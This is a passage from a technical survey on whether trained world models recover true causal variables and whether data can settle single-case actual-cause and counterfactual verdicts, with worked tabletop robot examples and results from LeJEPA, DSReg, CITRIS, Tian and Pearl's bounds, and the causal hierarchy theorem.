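| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |

The simulated images look much like the real ones. The main difference is that the real images contain noise from flickering lamps and an imperfect camera sensor, whereas the method assumes that the latents determine the image exactly. Gamella and colleagues suspect that this noise makes interventions hard to detect in the latent space. An ordinary network trained with labels reliably recovered all five variables, so the images did contain the necessary information.

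None of the three methods consistently recovered the variables from the real data, and most failed on the simulated data too. A method that compares several views of the same scene could not separate the two polariser angles, even when one view included a sensor reading that almost perfectly matched one of them. The experiment covers only a few methods and does little to test assumptions about the latent equations, since the experimenters chose those equations themselves. The failures are still a serious problem for anyone basing a verdict on such a method, because on the real images the contrastive algorithm produced a very different causal graph for each of five random seeds. An investigator could have reached a different verdict by changing only the seed.

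## What is proved about trained world models

World models usually learn from video, where most things in one frame are close to where they were in the frame before. This continuity, which separate still images lack, lets a learner look for variables that change as predictably as possible. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proved that LeJEPA, a current training method, can use this continuity to recover the true latent variables up to a rotation if the world has a particular form.

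### How LeJEPA recovers the latents

LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of network that has no decoder and learns by giving related inputs similar representations. Let z be the true latents in one frame, z′ the true latents in the next, and h(z) the encoder's output for the first frame. Training minimises the average squared distance between h(z) and h(z′). It also pushes the outputs towards a standard Gaussian distribution with independent components, because otherwise the encoder could reach zero distance by giving every frame the same output.

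The main theorem assumes that the latents are independent standard Gaussians and that each depends only on its own past, according to z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η. Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a latent's successive values.

Since every output has variance 1, minimising the distance between successive outputs is the same as maximising their correlation. Any function of Gaussian variables splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ between frames. If ρ is 0.9, a linear output has a correlation of 0.9, a purely quadratic one 0.81, and one with half its variance in each part 0.855. Any nonlinear part lowers the correlation, so the best encoder is linear. The Gaussian constraint then leaves only h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The proof checker Lean verified the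 argument, assuming some standard results.

This rules out the curved false solutions that still images allow, such as a map that rotates only the points in a thin ring. Such a map preserves the Gaussian distribution, but it makes successive frames less correlated because it is nonlinear. Klindt and colleagues tested a similar case, a mixing function that turns each point by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin, and the trained encoder undid it up to a rotation. An ordinary rotation of all the points is not ruled out, because it leaves the correlation between successive frames unchanged.

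They also proved a converse for independent latents that keep the same distribution over time and change by additive noise. It requires only that the encoder's outputs be uncorrelated and have variance 1. If every optimal encoder is linear, the latents must be Gaussian. With any other distribution, the most predictable function of a latent is monotonic but curved. Curvature alone would not affect an actual-cause verdict, because applying a monotonic function to each latent separately only relabels its values. But the objective also allows rotations of the curved outputs, which can mix the latents, because a rotation keeps the outputs uncorrelated and preserves the distances between them.

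Real training never reaches the optimum. Let δ be the amount by which the distance term exceeds its minimum, and ε the size of the error in the outputs' covariance matrix. Then, for some rotation or reflection Q, the average squared difference between h(z) and Qz is at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.11, which is small for latents with variance 1. With ρ = 0.99 and the same δ and ε, it is about 1.7, so the guarantee is much weaker when successive frames are nearly identical.

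The bound also limits only the average squared error over all states. A squared error of 100 in one state out of every thousand would add only 0.1 to that average. An actual-cause verdict concerns one occasion, often an unusual one such as a collision, and the encoder could be badly wrong there without violating the bound.

### Gaussian data and goal-directed data

On synthetic data that met the assumptions and had up to 2,048 true latents, a linear map from the learned representation explained more than 99.9% of the variance in those latents. At 4,096 latents, the variance explained fell to 66% with the default batch size, and a larger batch restored it. When Klindt and colleagues varied the shape of the latent distribution, linear recovery was best for Gaussian latents, as the converse theorem implies.

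They then used images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the assumed Gaussian process with high correlation, the encoder recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95 (1 is perfect). They also trained encoders on 10,000 episodes of an arm following a learned policy, and there the true angles explained at most half of the variance in the representation. For frames two steps apart, the encoder recovered the first joint with an R² of 0.73 and the second with an R² of 0.01.

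These trajectories violated several assumptions, including Gaussian latents and equal correlations. The unequal correlations alone could explain much of the failure at short intervals. The correlation between frames was 0.999 for the first joint and 0.996 for the second. In a Gaussian world, the square of the first joint's angle would have a correlation of about 0.998, so encoding that square would score better on the objective than encoding the second joint's angle. With frames 16 steps apart, the correlations were 0.981 and 0.963, which removes this advantage, and the R² for the second joint was 0.87.

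Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by exploration that resembles a random walk. This is a problem for attribution because the agents whose actions we want to judge usually pursue goals, and their experience is the kind of data on which recovery of the latent variables failed. An investigator might have to train a separate model on exploratory data from the same environment. The model also needs enough latent variables. When the world had eight latent variables and the encoder had fewer outputs, the encoder recovered as many variables as it had outputs and represented the others poorly. If a witness depends on a fact that the encoder represents poorly, we cannot hold that fact fixed in the model.

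### A rotation preserves plans but not verdicts

A rotation does not change the optimal plan in many planning problems. Klindt and colleagues proved that if the learned state is Qz and rotating the state does not change the cost of a plan, then planning in the learned space gives the same optimal actions at the same cost as planning with the true latents. Strictly, their condition means that costs depend on the state only through its distance from the origin. The result also holds for costs based on the distance to a goal, if the same encoder processes an image of the goal, because a rotation preserves the distance between any two points. In tests with 30 pairs of start and goal positions, plans made with the encoder trained on Gaussian data were about as good as plans made with the true joint angles.

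The same rotation can reverse an actual-cause verdict. Let A = 1 if a robot pushes the red block and 0 if it doesn't, and let z₁ and z₂ be the distances the red and blue blocks have moved towards a glass. The glass falls if either block moves more than 0.5. If the robot pushes, the red block moves by 1 and keeps the blue block from sliding. If it doesn't, the blue block slides by 1, so z₁ := A and z₂ := 1 − A. The robot's goal is to have the red block at 1 and the blue block at 0.

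Rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The table shows what happens under each action and under each way of holding one latent at its actual value.

| Situation | z₁ | z₂ | w₁ | w₂ | Distance to goal | Glass falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push (actual) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | Yes |
| No push | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | Yes |
| No push, hold z₂ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
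| No push, hold w₁ at 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | Yes |
| No push, hold w₂ at −0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | Yes |

The distances are the same in both sets of coordinates, so planning with either model leads to pushing. In the true variables, the push is an actual cause of the fall, with witness z₂ = 0. In the rotated variables, it is not a cause because it has no witness, as the glass still falls when either latent or both are held fixed. The same reversal occurs at any rotation angle between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, and the LeJEPA theorem doesn't limit the angle. A rotation can also change which latent variable counts as the cause of an alarm, as in the heat and humidity example. A model can therefore be good enough for choosing actions without settling what caused an outcome.

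### Separating latents by the pixels they affect

Rotating Gaussian latents doesn't change their distribution, so ruling out a rotation takes other evidence. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses each latent's "footprint", the set of pixels or other observed quantities that it affects. If red and blue affect different pixels, a variable that mixes them usually affects all the pixels that either one does. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation of a trained LeJEPA encoder's latents that gives the fewest links between latents and pixels. The table counts these links in three small cases.

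| Pixels red affects | Pixels blue affects | Links with true latents | Links after mixing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |

Zheng and colleagues proved that the fewest links occur only with the true latents, up to order and sign, if two further assumptions hold. The first is that no two latents have the same footprint, which excludes the last row of the table. The second is that a pixel's responses to different latents do not cancel in every state. For example, if a pixel's brightness were z₁ + z₂, the variable z₂ − z₁ would not affect it, and mixing would remove a link. Changing the order or sign only relabels the latents, so it preserves every actual-cause verdict if the equations are translated as well.

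The practical version estimates how the pixels respond to small changes in the representation around a sample of images, then finds the rotation that minimizes the sum of the absolute responses, rather than the number of links. It needs no labels or decoder. On two sets of rendered scenes with eight latents each, it raised the average correlation between learned and true latents from 0.625 to 0.958 and from 0.591 to 0.961. A linear map from the whole representation to the true latents was equally accurate before and after the rotation, since a rotation loses no information. On synthetic data with 2,048 latents, the correlation was still about 0.82. When two latents had identical footprints, the method recovered the pair together but not each one separately, as the theory predicts.

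The assumption about footprints can be hard to satisfy on a tabletop. A footprint includes every pixel that a latent affects in any appreciable share of states. In one set of test scenes, each object moved along its own lane, so the footprints differed. But two blocks that can go anywhere on the table can each affect every pixel of the tabletop, and the theorem then doesn't cover them. The practical version might still separate them, because at any one moment they usually affect different pixels. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

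DSReg also relies on LeJEPA's assumption that no latent affects another. Under that assumption, the red block cannot push or obstruct the blue one. The proof therefore shows that DSReg recovers the right variables in a setting without most of the interactions that make preemption possible. Klindt and colleagues describe dependent latents as an open question.

### What actions add

Actions can also reveal that the learned variables are a rotation of the true ones. Suppose an action moves the red block and leaves every other latent alone. The action has a link to only one true variable, but a rotation that mixes the red block with the blue one gives it two links, because both new variables respond. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) develops this idea by penalising the number of such links in models whose transitions depend on actions and past latents. The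 recovery can be partial, because rotating latents that the action doesn't affect adds no links from it. Without further assumptions, the penalty can also favour the wrong variables. If every push moves both blocks by the same amount, the action has links to both positions, but only one link if the variables are their sum and difference, since the difference doesn't change.

The results above all use what an action changes. Recording only which actions an agent chose gives weaker evidence. *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains this for world action models, which learn from demonstrations both to predict a scene and to choose actions. As with images alone, such a model can recode the true latents with any smooth invertible function, provided that it undoes the recoding before generating the image and before choosing the action. One of its variables could therefore mix a cube's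 position with the colour of the tablecloth, even though the demonstrator ignored the tablecloth.

A limit on the number of links helps here too. Cheng and colleagues assume that the learned rule for choosing actions has no more links from latents to actions than the true rule, that the way each part of the action responds to its causes varies enough between states, and that no links cancel by accident. Under these assumptions, the latents that the model uses to act are an invertible function of the latents that really cause the actions, with no contribution from the tablecloth. This holds even if the tablecloth's colour is correlated with the positions of the cubes, and it requires no interventions or information about time.

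In a synthetic test, four of 20 latents determined the action. The method selected four learned variables, which predicted the true four with an R² of 0.996, compared with 0.55 for four chosen at random. Setting the selected variables to zero multiplied the error in the predicted action by about 55, while setting the other 16 to zero multiplied it by 1.7.

The true latents of a large pretrained robot model are unknown, so Cheng and colleagues measured task success instead. On the four simulated kitchen tasks where their model did best, it succeeded 71.3% of the time with the full image, 60.3% with only the parts of the image it had selected, and 24.5% with the same number of random parts. These results support the model's choice of relevant parts, but they don't show that it has separated the causal variables within them.

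The theorem recovers the relevant latents only as a block. A robot that stacks one cube on another needs both positions, so both would be in the block, and the model might mix them. The theorem also concerns the causes of the robot's actions, so it could help an investigator who asks whether the tablecloth influenced the decision to push, but not one who asks whether the push knocked over the glass.

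### Records of interventions over time

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) assumes more informative data: a video with labels showing which variables someone intervened on at each step. The labels need not include the variables' values. Each variable may depend on any variables at the previous step, but not on others at the same step. The method assigns each learned latent either to one causal variable, whose intervention label it may use, or to a leftover group that uses no label.

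Soft interventions are enough here. With unordered images, they can leave a variable mixed with one that surrounds it, but the time order removes that ambiguity. If a learned variable for the blue block included some of the red block's position, it would respond immediately to an intervention on the red block, but this model has no link that would let it do so.

The labels must distinguish the variables. Lippe and colleagues show that, in some systems, two variables cannot be separated if they only ever receive interventions together or never receive any. Their example is a ball whose horizontal and vertical positions are Gaussian with constant variances. Any pair of perpendicular axes fits that data equally well, which is the same rotation ambiguity as in LeJEPA.

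Even with distinct interventions, the method recovers only the part of a variable that the interventions change. For example, if a ball moves freely inside one of two boxes and an intervention transfers it to the same place in the other box, the method learns a variable for which box the ball is in and puts its position within the box into the leftover group. A verdict that requires holding this position fixed would depend on variables that the theorem does not separate.

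On rendered scenes of a teapot with varying position, rotation and lighting, the two versions of the method matched the true variables with an average R² of 0.96 and 0.98, and the best alternative reached 0.78. In the optical experiment with coloured lamps and polarisers, Gamella and colleagues found that the method failed to recover the true variables from either the real images or the simulated ones, and they could not determine why.

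A later version called iCITRIS allows effects within a time step, which an investigator needs if the push and the fall happen between two frames. But *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that it requires perfect interventions. To separate any two variables, it also needs an intervention on exactly one of them, according to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*.

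*BISCUIT* (2023) does not need the labels. It assumes that an agent affects each variable through an unknown switch with two settings, such as whether a robot arm is touching an object, and it learns the switches together with the variables. The *BISCUIT UAI Poster* lists two main assumptions. Each variable must have its own pattern of interactions, so two objects that the robot always moves together would not qualify. The variable's behaviour must also differ enough between the two settings or over time. The method accurately identified the causal variables in three simulated data sets inspired by robotics.

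A learned switch for "the gripper touches the red block" is close to the kind of fact an investigator wants to hold fixed. But the switches describe the agent's own interactions with objects, whereas the crucial fact in the tabletop case, that the blue block did not hit the glass, concerns a relation between two objects.

### Objects, relations and combined guarantees

Object-based models divide an image among slots, ideally one for each object. The guarantees that Kori and Russo list may leave an object's attributes mixed together, so naming one group of them, such as position, requires the further assumption that this group is not mixed with the rest. Kori and Russo also add variables for relations between pairs of objects, each computed from the states of both objects.

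Relations are a natural place to look for a witness, but holding one fixed is odd if the model computes it from positions. If we hold "the blue block touches the glass" at false while the block slides up against the glass, the position and the relation contradict each other. The intervention makes physical sense only if contact is a separate event that something could prevent, and the definition of a relation doesn't determine whether it is.

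Theorems about different parts of a model must also be compatible. The table's first two columns summarise the components and conditions that Kori and Russo give, and the third applies the earlier results about recoding to them.

| Component | Remaining ambiguity or required condition | Can it change an actual-cause verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state | Affine map, or only order, scale and shift under stronger assumptions | Yes, if the map mixes variables |
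| Object slots | Order | No |
| Attributes of one object | Affine map within the object | Yes, if it mixes a fact to hold fixed with one that must change |
| Relations between objects | Order, scale and shift, as a condition rather than a proved result | No, if the condition holds |
| Causal graph | Direction of some arrows | Yes |
| Effects of actions | Must match after translation, with no hidden common cause of action and outcome | Yes, if there is a hidden common cause |
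| Utility | Must keep its value after translation | No |

According to Kori and Russo, such guarantees combine into one about policies only if a single translation converts the states, the actions, the parts of the state that each action affects, the transitions and the utilities. The best policies in the two models then correspond. This result covers more cost functions than the LeJEPA planning theorem, because it allows a cost that singles out the red block, as long as we translate that cost together with the state.

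A consistent translation between two models does not guarantee the same verdict. The rotated tabletop model translates consistently into the original, and its policies correspond, but its verdict on the push differs. For attribution, the translation must also be a relabelling, at least for the variables we change or hold fixed.

Recorded data can easily violate the condition on hidden common causes. Suppose a human operator pushes the block only when a colleague off camera is steadying the table. The model may learn that pushes rarely knock over the glass, which correctly predicts what happens when this operator pushes but misstates the effect of pushing itself. Randomising the actions would avoid the problem.

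### Agents that must contain a world model

Another group of theorems starts from what an agent can do and makes no assumption about how it was trained. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if its decisions stay close to optimal under a wide enough range of interventions on that environment. As an intervention gradually alters a probability, the best decision switches at some point, and where it switches gives information about the environment.

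Their theorem recovers a causal graph and its probabilities, but the graph's nodes are a fixed list of variables given in advance, and the interventions act on those variables. The theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect the other variables that matter for the agent's utility, which would exclude a push that moves a block into a glass. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to decisions that affect utility through intermediate variables.

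Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals over many steps, its policy contains enough information to simulate the environment. The proof supplies algorithms for extracting this information from the policy. The agent's choices can reveal a probability, for example. Suppose the agent can bet either that a glass will fall at most k times in 100 pushes or that it will fall more than k times. If a competent agent starts to prefer the first bet when k reaches about 30, the chance that a push knocks over the glass is about 30%.

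This theorem also takes the variables as given, since it assumes an environment with specified states that the agent observes fully. The algorithms extract the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that observe only part of the state. Kori and Russo remark that work of this kind still mostly treats a world model as a transition model.

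Behaviour alone could not show which internal variables an agent uses. In the tabletop example, an agent that plans with w₁ and w₂ pushes the block exactly when an agent that plans with z₁ and z₂ does, so an extraction algorithm that examines only choices would return the same result for both.

An investigator could use this by choosing the states, including one for whether the blue block hits the glass, and then estimating the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. This would work only if the agent competently pursues goals stated in terms of those states. Even then, it would give the probability that a glass falls after a push, not whether this glass would have fallen without the push.

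## Why known variables may leave a single case undecided

Suppose an investigator has the right variables, with agreed definitions of a push and a fall, and knows from unlimited experiments how often glasses fall with and without a push. The cause of one particular fall after a push may still be unknown, because these frequencies do not determine whether that glass would have fallen without the push.

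### Two equations for the same data

Let X = 1 if a robot pushes a glass and Y = 1 if the glass falls. The background condition U is a fair coin, independent of X. Consider two models:

- Model A: Y := U
- Model B: Y := X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1

The push has no effect in model A, but in model B it knocks over every glass that would otherwise have stood and keeps upright every glass that would otherwise have fallen.

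| U | X | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, a glass falls half the time when X = 0 and half the time when X = 1. This is true whether the robot chooses X or an experimenter sets it, because U is independent of X either way. So no amount of data on X and Y, passive or experimental, can distinguish the models.

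On one occasion, the robot pushed and the glass fell. Model A implies that U was 1, so the glass would have fallen anyway. There are no other variables to hold fixed, so X = 1 is not a cause of Y = 1. Model B implies that U was 0, so the glass would have stood without the push, and X = 1 is a but-for cause. Recoding the latent variables could not produce this difference in verdicts, because recoding leaves the context unchanged and the two models imply different contexts.

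*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses the same pair of models, with U relabelled, to describe a patient who took a treatment and died. A randomised trial has found that the treatment makes no difference to survival rates. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died in one model but would have lived in the other.

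### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the problem is not limited to the fair-coin example. In their terms, the counterfactual level "collapses" to the interventional level for a given model if every other model that matches it on all interventions also matches it on all counterfactuals. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that the models for which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. The theorem covers models that have finitely many variables, finitely many values for each variable, and no loops among their arrows.

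The proof handles the step from experiments to counterfactuals by swapping responses between background conditions. Suppose one glass falls whether or not the robot pushes it, another never falls, and we exchange what they do without a push. The first glass now falls only if pushed, and the second only if not pushed. The swap doesn't change the number of falls with a push or the number without one, but whether each glass falls now depends on the push. Making this swap for every glass turns model A into model B. The proof swaps only a small share of cases, which is possible in almost any model.

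In some models, experiments do determine every counterfactual. For example, if the glass falls exactly when the robot pushes it (Y := X), all glasses respond in the same way and there is nothing to swap. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure of size. It proves that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is topologically negligible.

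The theorem implies that at least one counterfactual is undetermined in almost every model, but not that all of them are. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* provides algorithms that compute the probability of a counterfactual from experiments whenever the causal graph makes this possible, and describes the graphs for which no method can.

### Markov equivalence

Observational data leave a separate ambiguity about the direction of the arrows, as with the three-variable chain and its reversal. These graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. Observational data identify a graph only up to this equivalence unless one makes further assumptions about the equations, as Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) note in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*.

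Bareinboim and colleagues give a version of the two chains with variables that are either 0 or 1. In one model, X is set by a fair coin flip, Z copies X, and Y copies Z, with occasional errors in each copy. In the other, the copying runs from Y to Z to X. With suitable error rates, the two models give every combination of values the same probability. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, then when X is set to 1, Y equals 1 in 82% of cases in the first model and 50% in the second.

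If all three variables equal 1 on some occasion, no copying error occurred, so X = 1 is a cause of Y = 1 in the first model but not in the second.

The data can rule out some arrangements of the arrows. If X and Y both affected Z and had no other connection, they would be independent, which the data would contradict. An experiment on X would distinguish the two chains, but no experiment on X distinguishes models A and B. In a video, the order of events often shows which way an arrow points, since a later frame cannot affect an earlier one, but not when both events fall between the same two frames.

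### Bounds on the probability of necessity

Even when the data do not determine a counterfactual, they may limit it. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity. This is the share of cases with X = 1 and Y = 1 that pass the but-for test, meaning that Y would have been 0 if X had been 0. It is 0 in model A and 1 in model B.

Suppose a robot decides at random whether to push, and glasses fall in 70% of trials with a push and 40% of trials without one. Let q be the share of glasses that would fall with or without a push. Then 0.7 − q would fall only if pushed, 0.4 − q would fall only if not pushed, and q − 0.1 would never fall. No share can be negative, so q lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The probability of necessity is (0.7 − q)/0.7, which lies between 43% and 86%. The table shows three models that fit the data.

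| Relation between the two responses | Falls either way | Only if pushed | Only if not pushed | Never falls | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As similar as possible | 40% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 43% |
| Independent | 28% | 42% | 12% | 18% | 60% |
| As different as possible | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 86% |

Tian and Pearl prove that such bounds cannot be improved without stronger assumptions. They also use the lower bound to explain why American courts often hold a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk. If nothing else affects both exposure and harm, doubling the risk makes the probability of necessity at least 50%, so the rule is a cautious test of whether the harm was more probably than not due to the exposure.

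Combining experiments with passive data can narrow the bounds, sometimes to a single value. Tian and Pearl give an example, with invented numbers, of a lawsuit over the death of a man who chose to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 people not given it. Among people who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users died. From the experiment alone, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 12.5% to 100%.

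But according to the experiment, 28 of the 2,000 people who chose for themselves would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Since 28 non-users did die, none of the users would have died without it. Apart from sampling error, the data therefore establish that the drug was a but-for cause of every death among its users, even though they don't determine the equations.

A probability of necessity of 0 is less conclusive. It means the but-for test fails in every case, but Suzy's throw also fails that test and is still an actual cause. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the measure is too crude for processes with several stages, where the intermediate steps matter. Values between 0 and 1 leave the single case undecided even if exact. If we knew the push was necessary for 43% of the falls, we would still have to find out whether this fall was one of them.

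More detailed knowledge of the case can help. Suppose half the glasses stand near the edge of the table. These always fall after a push and fall 80% of the time without one. The others fall 40% of the time after a push and never without one. The averages are still 70% and 40%. If a glass far from the edge fell after a push, the push was certainly necessary. If a glass near the edge fell after a push, the probability that the push was necessary is exactly 20%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops the general strategy of using incomplete causal knowledge to exclude some of the models that fit the data.

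### Monotone and one-to-one mechanisms

A common way to get a single value is to assume monotonicity, meaning that X never prevents Y. If a push can never save a glass, only the first row of the table remains, and the probability of necessity is 43%. The assumption also excludes model B.

Tian and Pearl derive a partial test of monotonicity. If monotonicity holds, the outcome's overall rate in passive data must lie between its rates in the two arms of the experiment. The drug data pass, since 15 deaths per 1,000 is between 14 and 16, but passing does not prove that the drug never saves anyone. Monotonicity is doubtful for the glass, because a push could move it away from the edge. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) proposes a conditional independence assumption as an alternative, but notes that both assumptions may fail in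 practice.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues instead restrict how the background condition U acts. They study bijective mechanisms, in which, for fixed values of the direct causes, each value of U gives a different outcome and every possible outcome has some U that produces it. An investigator who knows such a mechanism can work out U from what happened and then compute what would have happened otherwise.

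This condition doesn't distinguish A from B, because both are one-to-one. For a cause that is independent of U, the theorem of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also requires that the outcome always increases with U or always decreases with U, whatever the value of X. In model B the outcome increases with U when X = 0 and decreases when X = 1, so the requirement excludes it. (This is a different condition from monotonicity in X.)

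One-to-one mechanisms suit continuous outcomes better than yes-or-no ones. If U has two values and is independent of X, the chance of a fall must be either p or 1 − p for each action, so no such mechanism could produce falls in 70% of trials with one action and 40% with the other. But we can apply the idea to how far a glass slides.

Suppose someone shakes a table, and the glasses on it slide distances spread evenly between 0 and 10 cm, or between 0 and 20 cm if a robot also pushes them. An alarm sounds if a glass slides more than 7 cm. One pushed glass slid 16 cm, further than 80% of pushed glasses. If U acts in the same direction with and without a push, the glass would have kept its rank without the push, slid 8 cm and set off the alarm anyway. If U acts in opposite directions in the two cases, the glass's rank would have been reversed and it would have slid only 2 cm, so the push was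 a but-for cause of the alarm. Both mechanisms produce the same distribution of distances in every experiment.

Sometimes there are good reasons to assume a fixed direction. In a video-streaming example from Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, U is the capacity of a network link, and more capacity always means faster downloads, whatever video quality the player requests. They used simulated streaming records in which the player sometimes chose the quality at random. Their estimates of what would have happened at another quality had 4.1% of the squared error of a standard simulator.

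Their theorems also cover cases where the direction is unknown. If an observed variable changes the distribution of U enough, and accounts for any dependence between U and the cause, a one-to-one mechanism with some smoothness conditions is sufficient. A discrete analogue shows why. Suppose U is a fair coin in the kitchen but equals 1 in 90% of trials in the workshop. In the workshop, 90% of glasses fall without a push in both models, but with a push, 90% fall in model A and 10% in model B. If the same equation holds in both rooms, we can therefore use workshop trials to determine what caused a fall in the kitchen.

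### Results from 2025 and 2026

Outcomes with several dimensions, such as images, make the problem harder. A glass can slide both forwards and sideways, and it is unclear what it means for a two-dimensional outcome to increase with a two-dimensional U. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* that one-to-one mechanisms are not enough here because of the same rotations that prevent the recovery of independent Gaussian sources. If U consists of two independent Gaussians, rotating them whenever the robot pushes changes what each pushed glass would have done otherwise without changing any distribution.

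The proposed solution is to choose, from the mechanisms that turn U into the outcome, the one that minimises the average squared distance between U and the outcome. Under regularity conditions, this mechanism is unique for a given distribution of U, and it generalises the idea of keeping one's rank.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested the approach on points that lie on ellipses of unknown shape. Given one point and its angle, a model has to draw the rest of the ellipse, so the correct counterfactuals are known. When the angle was independent of the shape, the earlier method of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had an average error of 607%, and the new method had 0.76%. An otherwise similar model without the distance rule reached 2.3%, so the rule explains only part of the improvement. They also generated counterfactual chest X-rays, but caution that good scores on this task do not establish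 causal validity, because the true counterfactual images are unknown.

The least-distance rule is an assumption about the world that may not hold when there is friction. In *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, Tan, Chen and Du (2026) point out that contact and friction can reverse the effect of a disturbance. They use a condition called exogenous isomorphism, also studied in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025), to work out what is sufficient for identifying counterfactuals when such reversals are possible. Two models satisfy this condition if a single relabelling of each background condition turns one model's equations into the other's, whatever the values of the direct causes. Models A and B do not satisfy it, because the labels of U would have to stay the same when X = 0 and swap when X = 1.

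The condition correctly describes when two models agree on all counterfactuals, but we cannot verify from data that it holds. In any mechanism whose U is continuous, one-dimensional and independent of the direct causes, we can reverse the order of U for some values of those causes but not others. The new mechanism fits the same data but violates the condition. An engineer therefore has to exclude such models by assumption.

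Tan and colleagues do so with a network that learns when the direction flips and a training penalty that discourages erratic flips. On synthetic data with abrupt reversals, its error was 0.16, compared with about 0.73 for three other methods. In a door-opening task with a simulated robot, the network always correctly predicted whether an attempt would have succeeded under a different action. In a simulated pushing task, where reversals are rarer, it was right 56% of the time, while a simple linear model was right 75% of the time.

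### Random numbers in a world model

Many latent world models compute probabilities for the next latent state and then draw one at random. Suppose a model has correctly learned that glasses fall after 70% of pushes and 40% of the time otherwise. To simulate a trial, the program draws a number r between 0 and 1. It could use r in at least three ways, which correspond to the rows of the earlier table:

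- The glass falls if r is below 0.7 after a push, or below 0.4 without one.
- The rule is the same, but the program draws a new r for the counterfactual.
- The glass falls if r is below 0.7 after a push, or above 0.6 without one.

Training rewards accurate probabilities, so it does not favor any of the three programs, which all give the same probabilities. But if r was 0.65 in a simulated trial with a push, the first program implies that the push was necessary, while the third implies that the glass would have fallen anyway. A real fall has no recorded r, so an investigator can learn about the program, but not about the glass, from a verdict that depends on how the program uses its random numbers.

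The second approach is reasonable if the randomness is a basic feature of the system. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats language models this way, and finds that the output a model might have produced from a different input then has the same distribution as the output it produces when given that input. For a glass, the randomness mostly stands for details that a model of the glass leaves out, such as friction and the exact point of contact. Tian and Pearl note that their bounds assume such details stay the same between the actual and the imagined case. This assumption is plausible for physical devices but fails for quantum systems.

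In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) examine what a learner can estimate in practice. They draw many causal models from a chosen distribution and train a network to estimate a causal quantity using samples from each model. The quantity is computationally identifiable if the error stays within a chosen tolerance with a chosen probability.

In one test, the effect of a treatment depended on an observed trait and a hidden one. From 100 observations, the networks could estimate the average effect for people with a given observed trait, whatever kind of data they received. To estimate the effect on an individual, they needed pairs of records showing the same person with and without the treatment. Experimental pairs that matched only the observed trait did not help.

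The failures in this test do not prove that the individual effects could not be computed. In the version without random noise in the outcome, an untreated person's outcome depended only on the observed trait, so one could calculate the effect on any treated person by subtracting the untreated outcome for their trait from their actual outcome. Results also varied by network architecture, with one explaining 47% of the variation in individual effects and another 89% on the same noisy data, including the matched pairs.

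A deterministic transition avoids the problem of random numbers. If the latent state contains everything that affects the fall, the investigator can restart the model from the state before the push, leave out the push, and see whether the glass still falls. Models A and B could not then both fit the data, because U would be part of the state, and a single push with U = 0 would knock over the glass in B but not in A.

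This works only if the latent state is complete. A deterministic network that cannot represent where the glass stands would give the same prediction for glasses that fall and glasses that don't. Adding latent variables for position and friction makes the outcome more predictable, but it also gives the network more variables to mix. The rotated model of the red and blue blocks was deterministic, and it still gave the wrong verdict on the push.

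## Reading causal variables out of a trained network

The theorems above concern which variables a network ought to have learned. An investigator can also examine a particular trained network and look for the variables it uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability attempt this by describing the network's internal computation as an algorithm that people can follow.

### Variables of the network and variables of the world

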